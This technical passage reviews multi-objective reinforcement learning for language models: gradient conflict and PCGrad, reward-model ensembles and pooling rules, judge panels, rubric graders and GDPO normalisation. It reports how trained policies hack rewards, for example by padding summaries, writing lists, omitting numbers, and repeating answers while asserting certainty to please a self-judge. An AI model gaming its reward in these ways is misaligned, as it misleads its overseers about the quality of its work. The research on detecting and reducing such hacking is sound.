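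Sampling noise makes this worse. If the developer samples eight answers per prompt from that policy, 43% of the groups will contain no correct answer. Within those groups, rewards differ only because of brevity, so the update trains the policy only to be brief.

Lu and Jiang's rule predicts only the next training step, and their experiments show its limits. When they trained a small model to follow instructions, helpfulness declined, and its covariance with the combined score was negative on 42% of prompts. In maths, fewer than 1% of prompts had a negative covariance for any goal, yet accuracy fell from a peak of 0.50 to 0.36. Their theory also suggests that training can stall at a poor compromise when the policy gives the best answer very little probability, which may help to explain such cases and would make the outcome depend on the starting model.

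Flawed scores cause a different kind of failure. A weighted sum traces the Pareto front of the measured rewards, and changing the weights only moves the policy along that front. If the reward models have errors ε₁ and ε₂ on an answer, the combined score has an error of w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂, which multiplies the answer's probability, before normalisation, by exp((w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂)/β). A policy can therefore be Pareto-optimal by the measured rewards and still do worse than another policy on both goals by the gold rewards.

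### Gradient conflict

Another explanation for poor joint training is gradient conflict. A reward's gradient is the direction in parameter space in which that reward rises fastest. When two rewards' gradients have a negative inner product, a small step along one lowers the other reward. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured frequent conflicts between the gradients for maths and chat.

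Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) argue in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* that conflict between gradients does damage when two other conditions also hold. One gradient must be much larger than the other, so that it dominates the sum, and the landscape must be sharply curved, so that a step improves the dominant task less and harms the other more than expected from the gradients alone. Conflict is not harmful on its own, because the sum of the gradients still points towards a higher total.

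Their remedy, called PCGrad, removes the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them. If g₁ and g₂ conflict, it replaces g₁ with

g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂

and treats g₂ in the same way, using the original g₁. Gradients that do not conflict stay as they are. With more than two tasks, the method goes through the other tasks in random order.

For g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.5, 1), the inner product is −0.5. The squared length of g₂ is 1.25, so g₁ becomes (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−0.5, 1) = (0.8, 0.4). The squared length of the original g₁ is 1, so g₂ becomes (−0.5, 1) + 0.5 × (1, 0) = (0, 1). The combined update is (0.8, 1.4), compared with (0.5, 1) for the plain sum of the original vectors.

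The new update looks better for both goals mainly because it is 44% longer than the old one. Its inner product with g₁ is 0.8 instead of 0.5, and with g₂ it is 1 instead of 0.75. The two updates point in nearly the same direction, so a developer could get almost the same result by raising the learning rate. The new update equals 1.5g₁ + 1.4g₂, a weighted sum with weights of about 52:48.

PCGrad makes a substantial difference when one gradient is much larger than the other. If g₁ is (1, 0) and g₂ is (−3, 1), the plain sum is (−2, 1), which moves against the first goal. PCGrad gives (0.1, 1.3), which helps the first goal slightly and the second goal more. This is still a weighted sum of the two gradients, with about 75% of the weight on the first. For two goals, PCGrad amounts to choosing new weights at every step.

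PCGrad's guarantees are modest. Yu and colleagues prove that, for two tasks with convex (bowl-shaped) losses, it either minimises the total loss or reaches a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed. At such a point the projections reduce both gradients to zero, so training stops even if the developer wanted a different trade-off. They expect noise in real gradients to prevent this. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) argues that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, which makes its behaviour hard to analyse in general.

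### Do these methods beat well-chosen weights?

Two groups challenged this family of methods in 2022. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues compared PCGrad and several related methods with a plain, equally weighted sum. Once they added standard regularisation and stabilisation techniques to the plain sum, no special method consistently beat it in either supervised or reinforcement learning. Kurin and colleagues suspect that the special methods had mostly been reducing overfitting.

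Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022, *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*) trained models to translate from English into two languages. They varied each language's share of the data, which has the same effect as varying the weights. For French and Chinese, PCGrad and the other special methods all gave results on the same trade-off front as the weighted sums, and the weights they implied barely changed during most runs. For French and Romanian, where one language had 67 times as many examples as the other, a split of about 30:70 gave better results on held-out text in both languages than any special method.

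Xin and colleagues also suggest why earlier papers reported gains. Results varied six to seven times as much with the choice of a coarse set of learning rates as with the random seed, so a new method can easily appear better if the method it is compared with has a badly chosen learning rate.

The special methods also use more memory and train more slowly, because most of them need a separate gradient for each goal. Each stored gradient takes as much memory as the policy's weights at the same precision. In Xin and colleagues' translation runs, one such method cut training speed from 11.5 steps a second to 4.8. A model with four times as many layers, trained with an ordinary weighted sum, ran at 5.5 steps a second and improved the results in both languages.

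Xin and colleagues note that when the losses are convex, no algorithm can beat training to convergence with well-chosen weights on the losses. Hu and colleagues give a counterexample with narrow networks, where the losses are not convex. Neither result shows whether this holds for language models, and the 2022 experiments used much smaller networks, with 120 million parameters in the base translation model.

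In the broadest test on language models, Lu and Jiang trained several small models on maths problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity combined in nine ways. Four of these methods worked on the gradients, but PCGrad was not among them. On the two Qwen2.5 models, accuracy fell from its peak under nearly every method while the other goals improved. The largest drop, 0.42, came from a gradient method. On Qwen3-1.7B, only the plain sum showed this pattern, and all but one of the other methods improved all three goals.

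Some of the accuracy loss on Qwen2.5 came from training on several rewards. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on accuracy alone finished at 0.535, compared with 0.359 when trained on all three rewards. But gradient conflict does not seem to be the main cause, since accuracy fell even where the gradients did not strongly conflict. Part of the loss may be a trade-off between accuracy and conciseness, because the conciseness reward went only to answers shorter than the running average, so the model had to keep shortening its answers to earn it.

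The plain sum in these experiments used equal weights, so its failure on Qwen3 does not refute the claim about well-chosen weights. Lu and Jiang's own method tends to support that claim. It leaves the gradients unchanged and raises a goal's weight when that goal's covariance with the update falls below a target. At the highest target, accuracy ended up with 74% of the weight, and final accuracy on the 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 0.358 to 0.435, though responses became somewhat less concise.

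Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, report a more favourable result for changing the gradients. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models directly on preference pairs, without reward models, and found better trade-offs than existing methods based on weighted losses. They had to cap each goal's share of the correction at its weight, because gradients are noisy in networks this large and the unmodified method could shift too far towards the goal the user cared less about. They also prove that their method converges only to stationary points of the original weighted loss, where its gradient is zero. Training on the weighted loss could stop at the same points, so any advantage must come from reaching one faster or reaching a better one.

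## Experiments on ensembles of reward models

An ensemble needs a pooling rule to turn its members' scores for an answer into one reward. The convergence theorem of Monteiro Paes and colleagues covers only the mean, so experiments are needed to show which rule works best and how much it helps. The two main experiments, both from 2023, found that ensembles reduce reward hacking, but their results differ on whether ensembles eliminate it and which rule to use.

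### Pooling rules

Some rules take the mean, median or minimum of the reward models' scores. Others subtract a penalty for disagreement from the mean. Coste and colleagues subtract the variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, multiplied by a weight λ that the developer chooses. Eisenstein and colleagues subtract one standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

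Suppose five reward models score three answers. Answer A gets 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 6.0. Answer B gets 2.5 from all five. Answer C gets 4.0 from four of them and 2.0 from the fifth.

| Answer | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean − ½ variance | Mean − standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.80 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| B | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| C | 3.60 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 3.28 | 2.80 |

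The mean ranks A above B because a single score of 6.0 outweighs the other four, while all the other rules rank B higher. If the 6.0 is a mistake, a policy trained on the mean will learn to write more answers like A.

Only the minimum ranks B above C. Because it uses the lowest score in the ensemble, a policy can't gain by fooling one reward model, but one model's unfairly low score can also give a good answer a low reward.

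The ranking also depends on λ. With λ = 0.1 instead of 0.5, A scores 2.54 and beats B again. The right λ depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. The standard deviation only doubles, so λ can stay the same if the penalty uses the standard deviation instead.

Cautious ways of combining scores are noisier than the mean on ordinary answers, where no member is badly wrong. If the errors of five reward models are independent and normally distributed with variance σ², the mean has an error variance of 0.20σ², the median 0.29σ² and the minimum 0.45σ². The minimum has more than twice the error variance of the mean, so it is worth using only if large overestimates are common enough to outweigh the added noise.

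### Putting the scores on a common zero

Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so each reward model may have a different zero point for each prompt. These offsets do not change how answers to the same prompt rank by mean score. If one of five models adds 10 to its score for every answer to a prompt, each answer's mean score rises by 2 and the order of the answers stays the same.

Taking the minimum score does not work when the reward models have different zero points. If one of five models scores every answer to a prompt 10 points lower than the others do, the minimum is always that model's score, and the other four have no effect. The median can fail in a similar way, because when the models' scores lie in separate bands, it always comes from the model in the middle band. Penalties for disagreement also go wrong, because they treat a difference in zero points as disagreement about the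 quality of an answer.

Eisenstein and colleagues' correction adds 0.01 times the square of the two scores' sum to the training loss for each pair of answers. Scores of 7 and 5 predict the same preference as scores of 1 and −1, but the first pair adds 1.44 to the loss and the second adds nothing, so each model learns to centre its scores on zero. Models trained on labels for single answers, such as "supported by the source" or "not supported", already have a fixed zero.

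Reward models whose scores share a zero point can still differ in scale, and a model whose scores vary twice as much as the others' has twice as much influence on the mean. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) therefore also divide each model's scores by a scale factor that they set on separate data.

### A simulated test

Coste and colleagues adapted the simulation that Gao and colleagues used to measure reward hacking. Their gold reward model had 7 billion parameters and the policy 1.4 billion. The policy generated two answers to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled the better one. In one version of the data, the researchers flipped 25% of these labels at random to imitate disagreement among human labellers. Their five reward models differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples.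 Most of their results come from reward models of 44 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the gold model.

The first experiments used best-of-n, with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Without label noise, taking the mean, the minimum or the mean minus half the variance improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model. With noise, the improvement reached about 75%. Under noise, the plain mean showed reward hacking, with a gold score that peaked and then fell, but the minimum and the variance-penalised mean did not.

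The percentages sound more impressive than they are, because their size depends on where the reward's zero lies. Win rates avoid this problem. In the noisy experiment, the gold model scored the ensemble's choice higher than a single reward model's choice on about 58% of prompts, whichever rule the ensemble used. The mean won 57.8% of the time and the minimum 58.3%, so the mean's late decline made little difference. With reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, the mean won 72% of the time and the variance penalty 74%.

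The choice of rule mattered more when they trained the policy with PPO. The table shows win rates against policies trained on a single reward model, with 25% label noise.

| Size of each reward model | Mean | Mean − ½ variance |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 50.8% (±3.4) | 59.0% (±3.7) |
| 1.3 billion | 56.2% (±3.5) | 63.1% (±3.2) |

With the smallest reward models, averaging five scores was no better than using one. The mean probably did worse here because PPO can shift the policy towards answers that one reward model scores far too highly, whereas best-of-n can only choose among answers the starting model already writes. The variance among the reward models' scores supports this explanation. Under noise, it grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% with a mild variance penalty.

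Under PPO, even the cautious rules prevented reward hacking only when combined with a KL penalty. A weight of 0.01 was enough and did not noticeably reduce the final score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which prevented hacking but kept the policy so close to its starting point that the final score was much lower. A later run of 10,000 steps, more than three times the usual length, stayed stable with the ensemble and the small penalty.

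Training five reward models and keeping only the best one may not give the same benefit, because Coste and colleagues found no reliable way to pick it. In one set of five, the model with the highest validation loss (its error on comparisons held back from training) resisted hacking, while some with lower losses did not.

The sample answers show flaws that the gold score misses. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The policies trained on ensembles wrote more sensible paragraphs, but one of them put Seattle–Tacoma airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is roughly 14 miles south.

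### Human preferences and separate pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons of Reddit summaries and of assistant dialogue. They also studied how different an ensemble's members need to be. For each task and model size, they made 25 reward models by fine-tuning five separately pretrained models with five seeds each. They then compared five-member ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ones whose members shared a pretrained model and differed only in the fine-tuning seed.

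Ensemble members agreed much less often when they were pretrained separately. Two reward models of the largest size (3 billion parameters) picked the same summary as the best of 64 in 43% of cases if they shared a pretrained model, and in 26% if they did not.

A reward model's errors are also harder to detect using other models that share its pretraining. One reward model gave an average score of 0.67 to a randomly chosen summary and 2.88 to the summary it scored highest out of 64, an apparent gain of 2.21. Models from other pretraining runs gave the same top-scoring summaries an average of 2.35, which removed about a quarter of the gain. Models with the same pretraining gave them 2.63, revealing less than half as much overestimation.

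Eisenstein and colleagues judged the final answers with a still larger reward model, which they trained on the same preference data. The table gives the share of prompts on which this model scored the ensemble's choice above an answer from the starting policy. Each ensemble averaged its members' scores and chose the answer with the highest mean from 64 summaries or 32 dialogue replies.

| Task and reward model size | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
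|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Ensembles helped in every row of the table, and pretraining their members separately always helped more than only fine-tuning them separately. But a larger reward model often helped as much as an ensemble did. On summaries, five models of 770 million parameters each (3.85 billion in total) did no better than one model of 3 billion. Five of the smallest models did much worse than one of 770 million, despite having more parameters in total. On dialogue the comparison was closer, and the five 770-million-parameter models beat the single 3-billion one. A developer short of memory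 should therefore probably try a larger reward model first, unless they already use the largest available.

The limits of ensembles were clearer in reinforcement learning. Using their smallest reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues reduced the weight of the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01, which let the summarisation policy move further from its starting point. The larger model's score for the summaries fell from −0.40 to −1.78 when they trained on a single reward model. An ensemble of separately pretrained models prevented most of this damage, but the score still fell from −0.37 to −0.82. With the two larger sizes of reward model, the score did not fall at any penalty they tried when they trained on separately pretrained ensembles.

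A judge trained on the same preferences may share the reward models' mistakes, so the researchers also used PaLM 2, a general language model, to compare the answers. PaLM 2 also rated ensembles above single models. Its comparisons revealed more reward hacking under reinforcement learning, with win rates falling as policies moved further from their starting point, so the trained judge had evidently rated those policies too highly.

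### Mistakes that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then read the trained policies' answers and found patterns that the ensemble had not prevented. About 8% of the dialogue answers in the human data were lists, and labellers did not favour them. After training, about half of the answers were lists, both from the ensemble's policy and from the policies trained on three of its members separately. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries, but the ones they preferred were still far shorter than the policy's.

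A third task rewarded summaries that the source text supported. Policies learned to write less and leave out numbers, since a short, vague summary contains few claims that could be wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded this strategy, and ensembles brought only small gains.

An invented example shows why a different pooling rule would not have solved the problem. Suppose that five reward models add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for each extra sentence. Ten extra sentences then raise the mean and the median by 10 points, the minimum by 8, the mean minus one standard deviation by 8.6 and the mean minus half the variance by 9. Padding therefore raises the score under every rule. The variance penalty grows with the square of the number of extra sentences, so under that rule the score eventually stops rising, but only after 50 extra sentences.

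The reward models disagree most about answers near the boundary between good and bad, which their training data covers. Far from that data, they may all extrapolate the same rough pattern. Reinforcement learning tends to push a policy into those regions, where agreement among the models is least informative.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles with a small KL penalty eliminate reward hacking, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles only reduce it. Much of the difference comes from what each study could count as hacking.

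In the simulation, the gold model both labelled the training data and judged the results. If it scored lists too highly, the five reward models would learn to do the same, the policy would write more lists, and the gold score would rise. This would count as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues had a similar problem when they judged answers with a reward model trained on the same preferences, and by that measure their best ensembles also looked close to safe from reward hacking. They found the remaining hacks by using an outside judge and examining the text.

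The labels differed too. Random flips make reward models less accurate without favouring any particular kind of answer, so the errors are mostly scattered and an ensemble can remove them. Human choices contain patterns, such as a mild preference for longer summaries, that every reward model trained on them can learn and exaggerate.

The simulated result therefore shows that ensembles handle noise well, but the results on human preferences show that noise is only part of the problem. The human-preference results are the better guide to real training, where no gold model defines quality.

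The experiments also differ on taking the minimum reward, which Eisenstein and colleagues found worse overall. The size and quality of the reward models probably explain most of the difference. On summaries, the minimum was slightly better than the mean with reward models of 220 million parameters, with win rates of 72.7% and 72.1% under separate pretraining. With 3 billion parameters it was worse, at 88.3% against 90.0%. On dialogue it was worse than the mean at every size, and with the smallest models and shared pretraining it did no better than a single reward model.

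Most of the simulated reward models were smaller than any of these, and a quarter of their training labels were wrong. Such models are more likely to produce large overestimates, so a cautious rule like taking the minimum is worth the extra noise. With better reward models, taking the minimum mostly discards four useful scores. The differences are small either way, and the mean is a sensible default for reasonably good reward models, at least when choosing among sampled answers. For PPO with weak reward models, the evidence favours penalising disagreement between them.

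### How well disagreement signals error

Penalising disagreement makes sense only if reward models disagree more when they are wrong. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) had earlier cast doubt on this, using ensembles trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries. Each member started from the same pretrained model with a new output layer, and was trained on a random half of the comparisons.

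One experiment used an ensemble of reward models to decide which pairs of summaries people should label next. If disagreement between the models shows where they lack knowledge, labelling the pairs with the most disagreement should improve their accuracy with fewer labels. After 4,096 labels, the reward models trained this way were no more accurate than those trained on randomly chosen pairs.

To find out why, they trained one reward model on the full dataset and treated its predictions as the truth, so they could calculate the exact error of every ensemble prediction. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Even with 42 members, disagreement accounted for only about 13% of the variation in error.

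Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model. Later results on separate pretraining support this explanation, and the same weakness affects ensembles that share one encoder to save compute.

They did not train a policy, and a weak signal on ordinary summaries may still be useful against extreme ones. A penalty for disagreement can help if it catches the occasional answer to which one reward model gives 6.0 while four others give about 2.0, even if it doesn't rank every answer by its likely error. That would explain how disagreement could be a poor guide to labelling and still help in the PPO runs of Coste and colleagues.

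### Panels of language-model judges

Many developers now score answers by asking a general language model to judge whether they are correct or good. Experiments from 2026 suggest that judges from different companies make heavily overlapping mistakes, although one might expect their mistakes to be more independent than those of five copies of one reward model, because the judges are pretrained separately and often trained on different data.

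Afrin and Shihab tested all 31 panels that can be formed from five judges. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school maths problems, and each panel chose one answer per problem. On 120 test problems, the full panel chose correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

None of the more elaborate pooling rules was clearly better than the mean. The mean chose a correct answer on 12 of the 120 problems, the minimum on 13 and the best single judge on 9. At least one of the 32 answers was correct on 44 of the problems, so every panel chose a wrong answer on most of the problems where a correct one was available. The policy was very weak, solving only 3% of problems per attempt, and Afrin and Shihab did not use the panels for reinforcement learning. The experiment compares the pooling rules fairly, but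 it is weak evidence of how much a panel would help a strong policy.

In a separate test, they estimated that four judges reduced error only as much as about 1.5 independent judges would. This corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56 between the judges' errors. The four judges may be somewhat more independent than this, because the test measured error against another judge, whose own mistakes make the four look more alike than they are.

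In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used a panel of judges, each with 8 to 13 billion parameters, as the training reward. They trained two policies, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned half a point. At their normal settings, the judges accepted too many wrong answers for the policies to learn any caution, so Yue and Vance made them stricter until each accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

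The strict judges shared a tendency to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Training with one of these judges made the two policies refuse questions about 82% and 98% of the former capitals they had previously named correctly. Training with a majority vote of five judges made them refuse 85% and 95%. The vote could not help because the judges rejected the same correct answers. When one judge wrongly rejected an answer, at least two of three others also rejected it between 76% and 88% of the time.

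When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the policies trained with single strict judges gave the right answer to at least 90% of the questions they had refused, so training had not removed their ability to name the capitals.

Very few verdicts caused the damage. The 750 training questions included only 12 former capitals that the policy knew, and the panel rejected 10 or 11 of them. In a separate run, the researchers copied one judge's rejections and changed only its verdicts on those 12 answers. The larger policy refused 31% of former capitals it had not seen in training when all 12 answers earned a point, and 97% when none did.

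The judges underrated good answers, whereas the usual kind of reward hacking involves judges overrating bad ones. Cautious pooling does not protect against this error, and giving every judge a veto also rejects correct answers that only one judge underrates.

The policy's own answers gave a better signal than the panel. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question before training. They rewarded an answer if at least 20 of the samples agreed on it, and otherwise rewarded only "I don't know". The policies then refused just 9% and 11% of the former-capital questions. Across six combinations of policy and dataset, policies trained with this reward scored on average 0.2 points out of 100 lower on new questions than policies trained with the real answer key. The reward worked noticeably worse in one case, where the policy was confident about many wrong answers.

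### Rubric graders

Some training runs grade answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one at a time. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured hacking of these graders. It trained policies of 7 to 32 billion parameters, each against one grader, then rechecked their answers with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. A criterion counted as met only if all three agreed.

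Requiring three graders to agree before giving credit is the same as taking the minimum of their yes-or-no scores, so one mistaken "no" is enough to withhold credit. If each grader independently misses 5% of the criteria an answer really meets, the panel misses about 14%. Some of the credit the graders disagree on may therefore be deserved.

Voting can also be less accurate than the best single grader when graders vary in quality. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic graders, cites a test of 18 judges on difficult, disputed criteria. Each judge's score was the average of its accuracy on criteria that were met and its accuracy on criteria that were not, and the scores ranged from about 56% to 85%. If a developer combined a judge that is right 85% of the time with two that are right 56% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, the majority vote would be right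 only 73% of the time.

The review also describes a training run on medical questions with a weak grader. The share of newly credited criteria that the grader credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. This share did not rise with a stronger grader, which again suggests improving the grader before adding more graders. But even with the stronger grader, judges who did not use the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The problem was in the rubric, so more graders using the same rubric would not have fixed it.

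### Adding a few known answers

Afrin and Shihab prove that a mistake shared by every member of an ensemble cannot be detected from the members' scores alone. If every member gives one extra point to answers that sound confident, the scores look the same as they would if confident answers really were one point better. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs an outside measure of quality.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on school maths problems by asking a language model whether each answer was correct. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to "Yes". At first, the policy acted as its own judge. Accuracy rose above 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer and to state that no other conclusion was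 logical.

They then averaged the rewards from four judges built on models from different developers. One judge was still the policy itself, and the other three did not change during training. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. Averaging the logarithms of the judges' probabilities is fairly cautious, because one low probability greatly reduces the reward. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given 31%. The policy nevertheless learned stock phrases that most of the judges accepted.

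Rentschler and Roberts had more success when they gave a single judge the correct answers to some of the training problems. With answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy remained stable. With 1%, it fell slightly but did not collapse.

The logarithm may help explain why so few known answers were enough. Suppose an empty phrase earns an extra 0.1 points on each of 99 problems, or 9.9 in total. If the judge has the answer to the hundredth problem and gives "Yes" a probability of 1 in 22,000, the policy loses about 10 points, which cancels the gain. If the reward were limited to values between 0 and 1, the policy could lose at most 1 point on a single problem.

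The method needs answers known to be correct, which are easy to obtain for maths. For advice or summaries, the nearest equivalent is a fresh set of careful human judgements of the current policy's outputs. No experiment described here tests whether 1% of those would be enough.

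## Experiments on adding up accuracy, format and length rewards

Developers who can check answers by rule often award one point for a correct result, one for the required format and one for staying under a length limit, then train with GRPO on the total. These rewards contain far less error than a reward model's scores, so an ensemble has little error to average out. Training on the sum can still make a policy less accurate. In 2026 several teams traced this to how GRPO turns the sum into an advantage, or to the policy learning some rewards faster than others.

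### What GRPO does to the sum

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from Nvidia, use a very small example to show what GRPO loses when it divides summed rewards by the group's standard deviation. A policy writes two answers to a prompt, and each answer can earn two yes-or-no rewards. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.707 and 0.707. If the totals are 0 and 2, the gap is twice as large, but so is the standard deviation, and the advantages are again −0.707 and 0.707. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of answers. The convention in the earlier GRPO example would give ±1 in both cases.)

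*BalCapRL* (2026) proves a more general version, in which any two answers to a prompt with the same weighted sum get the same advantage, whatever mix of rewards produced it. This is reasonable if a developer gives accuracy and format equal weight, because they have decided that a point of one is worth a point of the other. It is harder to defend giving an answer that earned both rewards the same advantage as an answer that earned only one.

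### Normalising each reward first

Liu and colleagues' method, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), changes the order of the steps. It first takes each reward separately, subtracting the group's average for that reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then adds up the results, weighted if the developer has set weights. Finally, it subtracts the average of these sums over the whole batch and divides by their standard deviation.

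In the two-answer example, totals of 0 and 2 now give ±1.414 before the final step, because each reward contributes ±0.707. Totals of 0 and 1 still give ±0.707, because a reward contributes nothing when the answers tie on it. The final step stops the advantages from growing as developers add rewards, and Liu and colleagues found that runs without it occasionally failed to converge. Every group's advantages already average zero, so this step only divides the whole batch by one number, which preserves the two-to-one ratio.

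GDPO does not recover every distinction between answers. Liu and colleagues give the example of three answers that earn (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, and write that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages. The advantages are non-zero for each reward separately, but with equal weights they cancel exactly when added, so the policy learns nothing from that group, just as under GRPO. Liu and colleagues also count how many different advantage values each method can produce and find more under GDPO. A higher count does not necessarily mean better advantages, since arbitrary unequal weights would also increase it.

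The more important change is to the balance between the rewards. GDPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation, which gives it a weight that varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose one answer in 16 is correct and half are short. Accuracy then adds 3.75 to the correct answer's advantage, while length changes any answer's advantage by at most 0.97. In a plain sum, the corresponding distances from the average are 0.94 and 0.5, so GDPO roughly doubles the relative weight of accuracy on this hard problem.

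Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, proposed the same per-reward normalisation without the batch-wide step. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model to name aircraft, flowers and cars in photographs, with rewards for accuracy and format. Accuracy was 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points higher than with GRPO.

### Tool calling

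Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, where a model must pick a software function and fill in its inputs. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters for 100 steps, with four answers per question, and repeated each run five times. The table gives average results on a public tool-calling benchmark.

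| Model and training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5 billion, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5 billion, GRPO without standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion, untrained | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3 billion, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3 billion, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did better on both measures, though by less than a point on format for the larger model. The correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward, so it dominates a plain sum. GDPO removes that imbalance, which may explain some of the gain. A developer might get part of the benefit by multiplying the format reward by a constant.

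The third row shows results for a simpler remedy, GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, which DeepSeek-V3.2's developers also use. Totals of 0 and 1 then give advantages of ±0.5, and totals of 0 and 2 give ±1, which restores the missing distinction. But none of the five runs produced a correctly formatted answer on the benchmark.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) suggests a reason by showing that the division acts as an adaptive step size, with larger steps on prompts where the answers score alike. The untrained model gets the format right only 4.7% of the time, so 82% of groups of four would contain no well-formatted answer. When one does appear in a group whose answers are otherwise equally good, the totals differ by a single point. The division makes that point count as much as a larger gap would. Without it, correctness gaps of up to six points in other groups can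 outweigh the format reward.

Strict length limits in *TRiMS* (2026) made correct answers rare. Dividing by the resulting very small standard deviation produced huge advantages and unstable training, so *TRiMS* divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead.

### Maths with a length limit

The two rewards in the maths experiments compete more directly. A model gets one point for the right answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained two small versions of DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model for 500 steps on competition problems, generating 16 answers to each. The table shows results on AIME 2024, a US school competition and the hardest of their five benchmarks.

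| Model | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Over the limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Both methods made answers much shorter but reduced accuracy for all three models. GDPO reduced accuracy less, and hardly at all for the smallest model. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. The maths results also don't include the spread across repeated training runs.

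GDPO had fewer length violations than GRPO in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. It was more accurate in ten, tied in one and less accurate in four, so Liu and colleagues' claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO holds for length but not for accuracy. With the 7-billion-parameter model, GDPO was slightly less accurate on MATH (93.9% against 94.1%) and on Olympiad problems (59.7% against 60.2%). With Qwen3, it tied on MATH and was less accurate on two other benchmarks. Its clearest gains were on the hardest problems, where it gives a rare correct answer the most extra weight.

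### Why the easier reward wins early

Under both methods, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's length reward rose nearly to its maximum within about 100 steps, while its accuracy dropped. Accuracy then recovered and kept rising under GDPO, but under GRPO it recovered less and began to fall again after about 400 steps.

A policy can learn to write shorter answers without learning any mathematics, and it can learn this from almost any answer it writes. Correct answers to hard problems are much rarer, and a group without one trains the policy only to write less. GRPO also cancels the length weight in such a group, because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores, and multiplying every score by 0.5 halves the standard deviation too. This may be only part of the explanation, because the training runs included a filter that discards uninformative groups.

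Liu and colleagues tried to protect accuracy by lowering the weight on the length reward. With the 7-billion-parameter model, weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of AIME answers over the length limit by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit.

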